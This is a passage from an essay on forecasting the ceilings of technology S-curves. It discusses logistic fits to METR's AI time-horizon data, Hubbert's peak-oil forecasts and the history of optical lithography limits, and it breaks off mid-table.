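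AI labour also makes effort, the horizontal axis of the S-curve, harder to measure. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same 100 researchers for two years, AI agents come to do as much research as another 200, and the rate of progress stays the same. An analyst who counts only the employees will conclude that research productivity has not changed, when it has fallen to a third of its earlier level. The analyst has to count the agents' work as effort too, for example by adding the cost of running them to the research budget. Counting their output instead could overstate the effort. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that individual researchers can become more productive while their field advances more slowly, and that AI may make this worse because researchers who use similar models tend to arrive at similar ideas.

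## Fitting the curve and estimating its ceiling

An analyst who has chosen measures of performance and effort can fit a logistic function to the data and read off the ceiling, K. This estimate is often worthless if the technology is still far below its ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings start out almost identical. A close fit doesn't make the estimate more reliable, since many other curves would fit just as closely.

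### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic formula by e^(r(t − t0)) gives

P = K × e^(r(t − t0)) / (1 + e^(r(t − t0)))

Far below the ceiling, e^(r(t − t0)) is tiny, so the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and

P ≈ K × e^(r(t − t0)) = (K × e^(−r × t0)) × e^(rt)

This is exponential growth. Data from this stretch determine the growth rate r and the single number in brackets, but not K, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same number. If r is 1, for example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 0.69 time units later leaves that number unchanged.

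The logistic curve lies below the exponential by the fraction P/K, where P is the technology's current performance and K is its ceiling. A technology at 5% of its ceiling is therefore only 5% below where it would be with no ceiling.

Suppose two technologies both start at 1 point with a growth rate of 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 points and the other 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Difference |
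|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 17% |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 46% |
| 5 | 60 | 129 | 116% |

If each reading has a random error of about 10%, an analyst can't use the readings at times 1 and 2 to distinguish the technologies. Even an analyst who knew the starting level and growth rate exactly would have to average about 170 independent readings at time 1, or a dozen at time 2, before the gap was twice the standard error. At time 4 a single reading is usually enough, but by then the weaker technology is more than a third of the way to its ceiling.

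The same algebra gives a rough rule for small errors:

error in ceiling ≈ error in reading / share of the ceiling reached

A 10% error in the reading makes the ceiling uncertain by about 20% when the technology is halfway up the curve, 40% when it is a quarter of the way up, and 100% when it is a tenth of the way up. These figures understate the uncertainty, because the rule assumes the analyst already knows everything about the curve except its ceiling.

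### What simulated fits show

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They varied the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated the resulting errors. Their rule of thumb is that the uncertainty in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives a confidence level of 95% for much the same conditions.

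A 20% error in the estimated ceiling produces a larger percentage error in the estimated room for improvement. If a technology stands at 50 points and its estimated ceiling is 100, the true ceiling could be anywhere from 80 to 120. That leaves between 30 and 70 points to gain, so the estimate of 50 could be off by 40%.

The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody can know what share of the curve the data cover without knowing the ceiling. Suppose a technology at 50 points has a true ceiling of 500, but the fit gives 60. The analyst will think the data cover five sixths of the curve, when they cover a tenth, and will therefore report a small error.

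Fitted curves often underestimate the ceiling. Modis, who estimated in 2007 that he had fitted at least 15,000 S-curves to historical data, warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He attributes this to bad luck, since the error was within the range he expected.

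Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a simpler simulation. He took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, picked 16 random times and added a small random error to each reading. He then used a standard program to estimate the ceiling from those readings.

| Times covered | Highest share of the ceiling reached | Estimates of the ceiling |
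|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | 12% | Program found no solution |
| −5 to 0 | 50% | Program found no solution |
| −5 to 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 to 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Adding more points narrowed the range of estimates but did not fix the fits that had failed. These results are worse than the rule of thumb suggests, partly because the errors in Cook's data had the same typical size along the whole curve, 5% of the ceiling, which is several times the true reading at the earliest times. Both studies used simulated data, and a real technology may not follow a logistic curve, which would add an error that neither set of figures includes.

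Epidemiologists face the same difficulty. Vieira, Hiar and Cardoso (2020) forecast COVID-19 in Brazil and found that, with data only up to the inflection point, the uncertainty in the final number of cases can be about as large as the population under study. They addressed this by using information from a similar epidemic.

### METR's exponential and a rival logistic

In March 2025, METR fitted a trend to its estimates of AI models' time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. It plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and drew a straight line, which on that scale means exponential growth. The slope implied that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR also tried linear growth and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, but the exponential fitted much better.

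METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it takes a little over four years to grow from one hour to a month's work, or about 167 hours.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenged the exponential trend in AI capabilities by fitting a logistic function to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit would put the inflection point far in the future, but this fit put it at 6 June 2025. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, so there was little data from the part of the curve that was supposed to be flattening.

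They also proposed a two-part model:

horizon = c1 × base × (1 + c2 × reasoning)

Here c1 and c2 are constants, "base" is the ability a model has without reasoning training, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve over time. Suppose the base part has levelled off at 10 minutes and the reasoning term, c2 × reasoning, then climbs from 0 to 9. The horizon rises from 10 minutes to 100, so growth looks uninterrupted even though base ability has stopped improving. In the fit, the inflection point for base ability falls on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. After that, progress would level off unless there were another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

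Ge and colleagues scored each curve by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons. They don't state the unit, but the size of the figures implies that the horizons are in minutes, so the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | 204 | 14 |
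| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | 2,875 | 54 |

They acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it, that their curves had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that they had not validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one of their own. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. However, its full title states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", which is much stronger than those caveats allow.

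### Squared error in minutes and in logarithms

The large gap between 27 and 340 comes mostly from the choice of scale. Suppose two models have true time horizons of 4 and 137 minutes, close to METR's early estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Curve A predicts 1 and 137 minutes, and Curve B predicts 4 and 110.

| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in minutes | 3² + 0² = 9 | 0² + 27² = 729 |
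| Squared error in doublings | 2² + 0² = 4 | 0² + 0.32² = 0.10 |

Curve A's squared error is 81 times smaller than Curve B's when measured in minutes, even though Curve A is off by a factor of four for the weaker model. If the error is measured in doublings (base-2 logarithms) instead, Curve B's is 40 times smaller. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons, while squared error in logarithms gives a 20% miss the same weight for every model.

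METR fitted its exponential to minimize error in logarithms, while Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic to minimize error in minutes. Ge and colleagues then compared the two curves by their error in minutes, which favored the logistic because only it had been fitted to that measure. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

There is a good argument for measuring errors in minutes, which gives more weight to the latest models, because those models carry nearly all the information about a ceiling. But a logarithmic scale better matches the uncertainty in the data. METR (2026) estimates that the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of 2 in both directions. For a horizon of 137 minutes, that is a range of roughly 70 to 270 minutes. With that much uncertainty, the difference between typical errors of 5 and 18 minutes is poor evidence for either curve.

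### Checking the logistic against later models

The fitted logistic implies a ceiling that later models could test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. Ge and colleagues don't state that value, but it can be estimated from two models released on either side of the date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The fitted curve may not pass through that point, but any value between the two horizons gives a ceiling of 3.1 to 3.7 hours.

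METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so a fair test has to adjust for the change. If the new tasks would have raised the whole upper part of the curve by 55% too, the ceiling becomes 5.3 hours.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep curves had made the estimated success rate fall too slowly as tasks got longer. For the strongest models, this overstated the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

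| Model | Time horizon (hours) | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling | Multiple of the 5.3-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | at least 4.7 | at least 3.0 |

Opus 4.5 exceeds the ceiling only if one ignores the change of tasks. Opus 4.6 is well above it either way, but its horizon is very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR checked the estimate, it fell to about 7 hours with publicly available tasks excluded, and to 5 hours 20 minutes after also allowing for errors in the human times. A determined defender of the logistic could therefore have dismissed the Opus 4.6 estimate as unreliable.

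Mythos Preview made that much harder, and by November 2026 it was no longer reasonable. METR's update that month, by Kinniment and colleagues, used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

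The growth rate is also evidence against the logistic. Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls from the start, so each doubling should have taken longer than the last. But *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 data, found that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.5 months for models since 2024. Its author expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' computing budgets. There is no sign of that slowdown yet in the November figure.

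The two-part model did somewhat better because its projections stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026, but that trend was too slow. GPT-5 scored 214 minutes on the new tasks in August 2025, and doubling that every seven months gives 8.7 hours by May 2026. METR's figure for Mythos Preview, published that month, was at least 16 hours. The 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January gives about 15 hours. An exponential curve still fit, but the original seven-month rate gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of nearly two within nine months.

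These tests rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but they don't prove that AI has no ceiling, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would have passed all of them.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, tested this. Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible values for each unknown and use the data to narrow it. The reanalysis estimated every AI model's ability and every task's difficulty together, as if the models were students sitting an exam and the tasks were its questions. It then fitted four curves to ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon.

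| Shape of ability over time | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | Almost never | Almost never |

All four fitted the past about equally well, even when the analysis included older models. Their forecasts differ because they assume different shapes, so each forecast date depends mostly on that assumption. The true uncertainty is even wider, because the reanalysis treated the human working times as exact.

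METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that it has seen no sign of the exponential slowing down, but a logistic with a high enough ceiling would show no sign of slowing either. The second is that the left side of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't justify extending the exponential indefinitely, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, and we can't confirm that ceiling from the data either.

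The curve's shape also depends on how quickly tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over time, but they see no reason to expect difficulty to rise evenly on longer tasks. If it rose unusually steeply between 100 and 200 hours, measured horizons could flatten there while the models' underlying ability kept improving at the same rate.

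### Reporting a range of ceilings

A fitted curve estimates the growth rate more reliably than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long people take on the tasks, including on attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

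An analyst can report every value of the ceiling, K, that is consistent with the data. To identify these values, the analyst fixes K, finds the growth rate and midpoint that best fit the data, records how well the curve fits, and repeats for other values of K.

For the hypothetical technology with a true ceiling of 1,000, an analyst might have only the first four readings, 1, 2.71, 7.34 and 19.7, each with an error of about 10%.

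| Assumed ceiling | Best growth rate | Largest miss | Forecast for time 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.23 | 15% | 30 |
| 50 | 1.13 | 8% | 49 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 3% | 94 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0% | 523 |
| None | 0.99 | under 1% | 1,050 |

A standard statistical test at the 95% level rejects a ceiling of 30 but none of the others. The analyst should therefore report that the ceiling is above 30 and that the data do not establish an upper limit for it. A ceiling of 100 should have made the last reading 14% lower, but it still fits well because a slightly faster growth rate makes up most of the difference.

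A lower limit like this can still resolve some questions. If a company needs the technology to reach 25 points, it can conclude from the data that the ceiling is high enough. But if it needs 500 points, it can't use the fit to decide whether to invest, and fitting a more elaborate curve to the same four readings won't help.

The range becomes narrow enough for a forecast when the technology has clearly passed its inflection point, or when information from outside the curve fixes K. Chemists could fix K for phthalic anhydride by counting carbon atoms. Similarly, the geologist M. King Hubbert took the total for oil from separate estimates of how much producers could ever recover, so the accuracy of his forecasts depended on those estimates.

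## What went right and wrong in Hubbert's forecasts of peak oil

Hubbert, who worked for Shell, based his ceiling on surveys of oil-bearing rock. In 1956 he forecast that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it did peak in 1970. But his ceiling was too low, and US producers now extract far more oil each year than they did in 1970.

### How an estimate of the total fixes the peak

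The S-curve here is cumulative production, all the oil extracted so far. Its ceiling is the total that producers will ever extract. Its slope is annual production, so its inflection point is the year production peaks.

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) reasoned that yearly production of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under the production curve equals the total extracted, so knowing the total limits the possible shapes of the curve.

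For the United States, Hubbert started from another geologist's estimate of 110 billion barrels on land. He raised it to 130 billion, partly because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. Producers had already extracted 52.5 billion of these 150 billion barrels. Production was still rising, so the peak lay ahead, but a late peak would have left too little oil for the long decline. Hubbert drew the curve by hand and put the peak at about 1965. He then drew a second curve in case the true total was 200 billion barrels, a third more, and the peak moved only five years later, to about 1970.

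The logistic function, which Hubbert adopted later, gives similar dates. If Q is cumulative production and K is the total,

yearly production = rQ(1 − Q/K)

years until the peak = ln(K/Q − 1) / r

US producers extracted 2.42 billion barrels in 1955. If the total is 150 billion barrels, r is 2.42 / (52.5 × 0.65), or 0.071, and the peak comes 8.7 years after the start of 1956. The table shows the same calculation for other totals, including two rival estimates from the time. The US Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels reasonable, and a scientist at the US Geological Survey called 590 billion conservative.

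| Assumed total (billion barrels) | Peak year | Production in peak year (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 1983 | 4.2 |
| 590 | 2001 | 7.5 |

On a logistic curve, producers extract half of any additional oil before the peak. Raising the estimated total from 150 to 200 billion barrels therefore adds 25 billion before the peak, only about eight years of production at 3 billion a year. A moderate error in the total would not have moved Hubbert's date much, so a correct date is weak evidence that the total was right.

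### US production since 1956

US crude oil production reached 9.64 million barrels a day in 1970, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*. It then declined for 38 years, to about 5 million in 2008 (Deming, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, 2023). Shale reversed the decline, and production passed the 1970 record in 2018 (EIA, *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record*, 2019). EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives 13.7 million for 2025 and forecasts 13.9 million for 2026.

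The next table compares these figures with the logistic versions of Hubbert's two curves, in millions of barrels a day.

| Year | Curve for 150 billion barrels | Curve for 200 billion barrels | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 1976 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 2008 | 1.2 | 3.0 | about 5 |
| 2018 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 13.7 |

Hubbert's upper curve stayed close to actual production for two decades, but by 2008 it was about 40% too low. In 2025, actual production was nearly twelve times the forecast.

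Hubbert deserves somewhat less credit for the date than he usually gets. His own estimate of total recoverable oil gave a peak in 1965. He got the 1970 date by arbitrarily adding 50 billion barrels to that estimate, according to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*. Between 1957 and 1968, the Texas Railroad Commission's production limits kept more than half of the state's capacity idle, and without them the peak could easily have come in a different year.

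Even so, the 1970 peak made Hubbert famous. Deming recounts that in 1990 the US National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof". One correct date could not prove the theory, since a wide range of assumed totals for recoverable oil and curve shapes would have put the peak around that time.

### Forecasts for the world

Hubbert estimated the world's total recoverable oil at 1,250 billion barrels and predicted that production would peak in about 2000. The total was already uncertain when he published it. He had raised the Middle East's share from an earlier estimate of 155 billion barrels to 375 billion, and he warned that the new figure was only a rough order of magnitude.

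Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived Hubbert's method in *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998). According to Deming, they forecast that world oil production would peak shortly after 2000 and then decline irreversibly.

The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes used a variant that Resilience's *A Tale of Four Predictions* calls Hubbert linearization. Dividing the logistic formula for yearly production by Q gives

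yearly production / Q = r − (r/K)Q

which is a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals K. Suppose yearly production is 6% of cumulative production when Q is 50 billion barrels and 4% when Q is 100 billion. The line loses two percentage points per 50 billion barrels and reaches zero at 200 billion, so production should peak at about 100 billion. The method needs no geological survey, but it takes the ceiling from the curve again and so has the usual weakness of logistic fits. In *Beyond Oil* (2005), Deffeyes put the world peak in late 2005.

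World production of crude oil and condensate (a light oil that comes up with natural gas) was about 74 million barrels a day that year. In 2025 it was about 86 million, calculated from US production of 13.586 million and the US share of 15.8% in Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* At that rate, the world would use up Hubbert's entire 1,250 billion barrels in 40 years.

Production fell sharply in 2026 because of war in the Gulf. The EIA estimates that the fighting kept 10.9 million barrels a day of crude production shut in during May, the worst month, and 4.8 million in September. By October, total supply, which includes other liquid fuels as well as crude, had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day, 2.9 million below a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). An analyst who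 fitted a Hubbert curve to the summer's data without knowing about the war could easily have concluded that world production had passed its peak.

### Why the ceiling rose

Hubbert's totals covered only the oil that producers could extract with 1956 methods, which he noted were recovering about a third of the oil underground. If 150 billion barrels was a third, there were about 450 billion underground, and recovering half of that would have raised the total to 225 billion without any new fields.

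Hubbert considered better extraction methods, but he thought any improvement in the next 10 or 15 years would come too slowly to change the date of the peak and would mostly make the later decline gentler. That was a good forecast for about half a century. Then producers combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, and began extracting large amounts of oil from rock that had previously released very little.

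Price matters too, because a barrel counts as recoverable only if someone will pay to extract it. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which oil executives put the average break-even price at $69 a barrel in the Midland Basin, part of the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico. The US oil price averaged $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026, so drilling that would have lost money in 2025 could make a profit in 2026. Better techniques can also raise production despite a lower price. EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026) reports that Permian production grew 4% in 2025 even though the price fell by $12.

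Hubbert's own paper included evidence that a region's oil production can peak more than once. Illinois had an oil boom from about 1905, when geologists could find oil only by studying surface rocks, and production then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 prospectors began using the seismograph, which maps buried rock with sound waves, and production reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert explained all this and expected a third cycle in Illinois. Yet he forecast a single peak for the whole country, like Ohio's, where production had declined since about 1896. By 2019 Ohio's production had also exceeded its old peak.

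The economist Richard Gonzalez objected in 1957 that better techniques and new discoveries would prove an estimate of 150 to 200 billion barrels too low. He was right, as US producers had extracted 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021. But the higher estimates would have been worse guides to the following decades. A total of 300 billion implies a peak in 1983, and reaching 590 billion would take about 70 more years at the 2025 rate. Hubbert's critics understood better than he did why the recoverable total would grow, but they could not predict by how much or when.

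### Whether conventional oil followed the curve

Hubbert's defenders reply that he was forecasting conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells, and that shale is a different resource. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited*, for example, argues that production in the Lower 48 (all states except Alaska and Hawaii) peaked in 1970 as predicted and then fell fairly steadily. The EIA's figures support this for the early years, showing a 17% fall between 1970 and 1977. The later recovery also came mainly from rock that producers could not have used profitably in 1956.

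Hubbert's estimate of total production fits less well. Roughly 40 billion of the 239 billion barrels were produced between 2009 and 2021, so producers had extracted almost 200 billion by the end of 2008, before shale had contributed much. That was nearly all of Hubbert's larger total, and they were still extracting 1.8 billion barrels a year. Production had fallen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1970. If that decline had continued indefinitely, they would have extracted about 100 billion barrels more. Some of this excess comes from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and produced more oil than Texas in 1988, so the error for the Lower 48 is smaller.

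The defence also depends on what counts as conventional oil. Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, notes that Campbell left out deep offshore and heavy oil, while economists put little weight on such distinctions because one kind of oil can replace another. The two sides often argue as if they were forecasting the same quantity, but they are not. If "conventional" means whatever producers already knew how to extract, oil produced with new techniques can never count against the forecast.

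Hubbert's wording partly supports his defenders, since he limited his total to existing methods. He also counted oil shale separately, but oil shale is rock that yields oil only when heated. Most of the recent growth is ordinary crude oil from rock with very small pores, and his forecast was for crude oil. The defence works reasonably well for a forecast of what the methods of 1956 could have produced, but not for the forecast people used, which was about how much oil the country would have.

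### Tests of the bell-shaped curve

Even with the correct total, a forecast would get the peak wrong if production did not follow the assumed curve. Laherrère defended the bell shape by arguing that more than 20,000 US producers acted at random. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell-shaped distribution. Brandt replies that the theorem describes how often different values occur, whereas an oil curve shows production over time. Producers are also not independent, because they respond to the same prices, regulations and transport costs.

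Brandt compared how well six curves fit the production records of 139 regions, from US states to continents. Three were symmetric: a bell curve, a straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall. The other three allowed the decline to be faster or slower than the rise. In most regions that had passed their peak, production fell more slowly than it had risen. When that happens, more than half of the oil is produced after the peak, so an analyst who estimates the total by doubling cumulative production at the peak will underestimate it.

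Brandt tested only how well the curves fitted past data. Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* describes a test of the method's predictions in two old oil regions, California's San Joaquin Valley and the Permian Basin. The method underestimated recovery in both. Two regions are a small sample, and a critic of the method chose them, but the Permian failure is important because the basin supplied about 48% of US crude oil in 2025.

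A Hubbert curve can fit production data well even when depletion did not cause the decline. Deming cites Peter McCabe's finding that production of anthracite, a hard coal, in Pennsylvania closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve. Production declined because demand fell, not because the coal ran out.

### What carries over to technologies

The amount of oil in the ground is a physical limit, but it was about three times Hubbert's lower estimate of recoverable oil, far too high to date the peak. The recoverable amount was low enough to give a date, but it changed with technique and price. Limits on technologies often involve the same trade-off between being fixed and being useful for forecasting. The limit on making phthalic anhydride from naphthalene holds for any process, whereas the expected limit on ferrite heads depended on how precisely engineers thought they could make the heads.

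Anyone who proposes a ceiling should therefore list the methods it assumes and check how much estimates of it have changed. If the estimate has more than doubled within a few years, as the one for Middle Eastern oil had, the current figure will probably change too.

Hubbert's bell-shaped curve does not apply to a technology's performance. Oil production must eventually fall to zero because each barrel extracted leaves one fewer in the ground, but using a technology does not use up its performance. A processor design that reaches 3 GHz can keep running at that speed. The counterpart of yearly oil production is the yearly improvement in performance. A peak in yearly improvement marks only the inflection point of the S-curve, and users keep everything gained so far even if improvement stops.

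Geologists can drill test wells to estimate how much oil remains, but engineers have no comparable way to estimate how many improvements remain to be invented. The comparison with oil works better for a technology's inputs, such as the internet text that Sutskever likened to fossil fuel, although training a model on text does not use the text up.

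## Testing arguments that a physical or input limit is near

Some forecasters calculate how far a technology can go from a law of physics or a scarce input, instead of fitting a curve to its past progress. Such a calculation is easier to check than a fitted ceiling because engineers can investigate each quantity in it separately. It can still be badly wrong, as forecasts about chip lithography were for decades.

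### The resolution limit of optical lithography

Chipmakers use optical lithography to print circuits. A machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern, and a lens focuses the image on a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. The smallest feature it can print is

smallest feature = process factor × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, so it is generally higher for larger lenses. The process factor covers everything else, including the mask, the resist and how well the chipmaker controls the process.

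Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how experts used this formula in 1977. They took the process factor to be 1, believed that the aperture could not go much above 0.167, and thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths shorter than about 240 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). That gave a limit of

1 × 240 / 0.167 = 1,440 nm

They expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

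The aperture figure came partly from a second formula. A larger aperture keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chipmakers wanted the depth of focus to be three times the smallest feature, to leave a margin for error. If the depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture² and the smallest feature is wavelength / aperture, this requires a numerical aperture of 0.5/3, or about 0.167, at any wavelength.

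Henderson found that by 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 200 nm and expected a replacement within three or four years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore saw no way for conventional optics to get past 180 nm. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level" (1,000 nm), but he thought that this time the materials themselves would force a change. In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (2002), Levinson expected chipmakers to need a successor to optical lithography from the 45 nm generation onwards, unless an invention significantly changed it. In *Optical litho* (2004), Brueck calculated a limit of 37 nm for a single exposure.

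| Date | Forecaster | Forecast limit | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Industry experts | 1,440 nm | Well under 1,000 nm by 1994 |
| 1994 | Industry experts | About 200 nm | 130 nm by 2002 |
| 1995 | Moore | 180 nm | 130 nm by 2002 |
| 2002 | Levinson | 65 nm generation | About 40 nm in one exposure |
| 2004 | Brueck | 37 nm in one exposure | About 40 nm in one exposure |

The 130 nm result comes from Resor's *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit* (2002). The 40 nm result follows from Goossens's *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law*, which gives a wavelength of 193 nm, a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a process factor just under 0.30. Engineers reached that aperture by putting water between the lens and the wafer, arguably the kind of invention Levinson had allowed for.

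Brueck's forecast did best because he used a process factor of 0.25, the lowest value that physics permits for a repeating pattern printed in one exposure. But using that value did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Semiconductor Digest reports that Denis Buss of Texas Instruments also used 0.25 and arrived at 70 nm for 193 nm light. His result implies a numerical aperture of about 0.69, whereas Brueck used 1.3, which accounts for the whole difference between their forecasts.

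### Where the early forecasts went wrong

Henderson traced the errors to assumptions about users, components and complementary technologies. The users, chipmakers, learned to control focus so well that by the early 1990s they could accept a depth of focus about equal to the size of the smallest feature. At that depth, the second formula allows an aperture of 0.5.

The components were mainly lenses. The reflective optics in the machines that dominated between 1974 and 1980 could reach an aperture of little more than 0.167. Machines with refractive lenses, which can have much larger apertures, appeared in 1978. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the industry soon afterwards and made a series of breakthroughs in lens design.

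The complementary technologies were the masks and resists that chipmakers use with the machine. Together with better process control, they lowered the process factor to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories.

| Assumptions | Process factor | Aperture | Limit at 240 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of 1977 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1,440 nm |
| Better lenses and focus control | 1.0 | 0.5 | 480 nm |
| Better masks and resists too, in production | 0.8 | 0.5 | 384 nm |
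| Better masks and resists too, in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 nm |

The limit fell six-fold without any change in the wavelength, which the experts had regarded as the real barrier.

The improvements also meant that rival technologies had to print smaller features to compete. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nm. By 1994 an X-ray machine had to reach about 100 nm to be worth buying, and nobody could make reliable masks for features that small. IBM alone had spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography.

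Henderson, who interviewed over a hundred people in the industry, argues that experts had worked with one design for so long that they mistook its current performance for an absolute limit. She concludes that deriving limits from a technology's internal structure may be fundamentally misleading. History since 1994 suggests a narrower conclusion, because the 0.25 floor has held for single exposures. The experts of 1977 went wrong mostly by treating temporary figures as equally fixed.

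### How surrounding technologies prolong an old one

Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied all ten generations of lithography machine released between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer features at launch than the machine it was meant to replace, but some took over within a few years and others never did. Adner and Kapoor sorted the cases by whether the new machine needed major advances in masks and resists, and by whether the old one still had much room to improve.

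| New machine needed new masks or resists | Old machine could improve a lot | Cases | Time for new machine to overtake |
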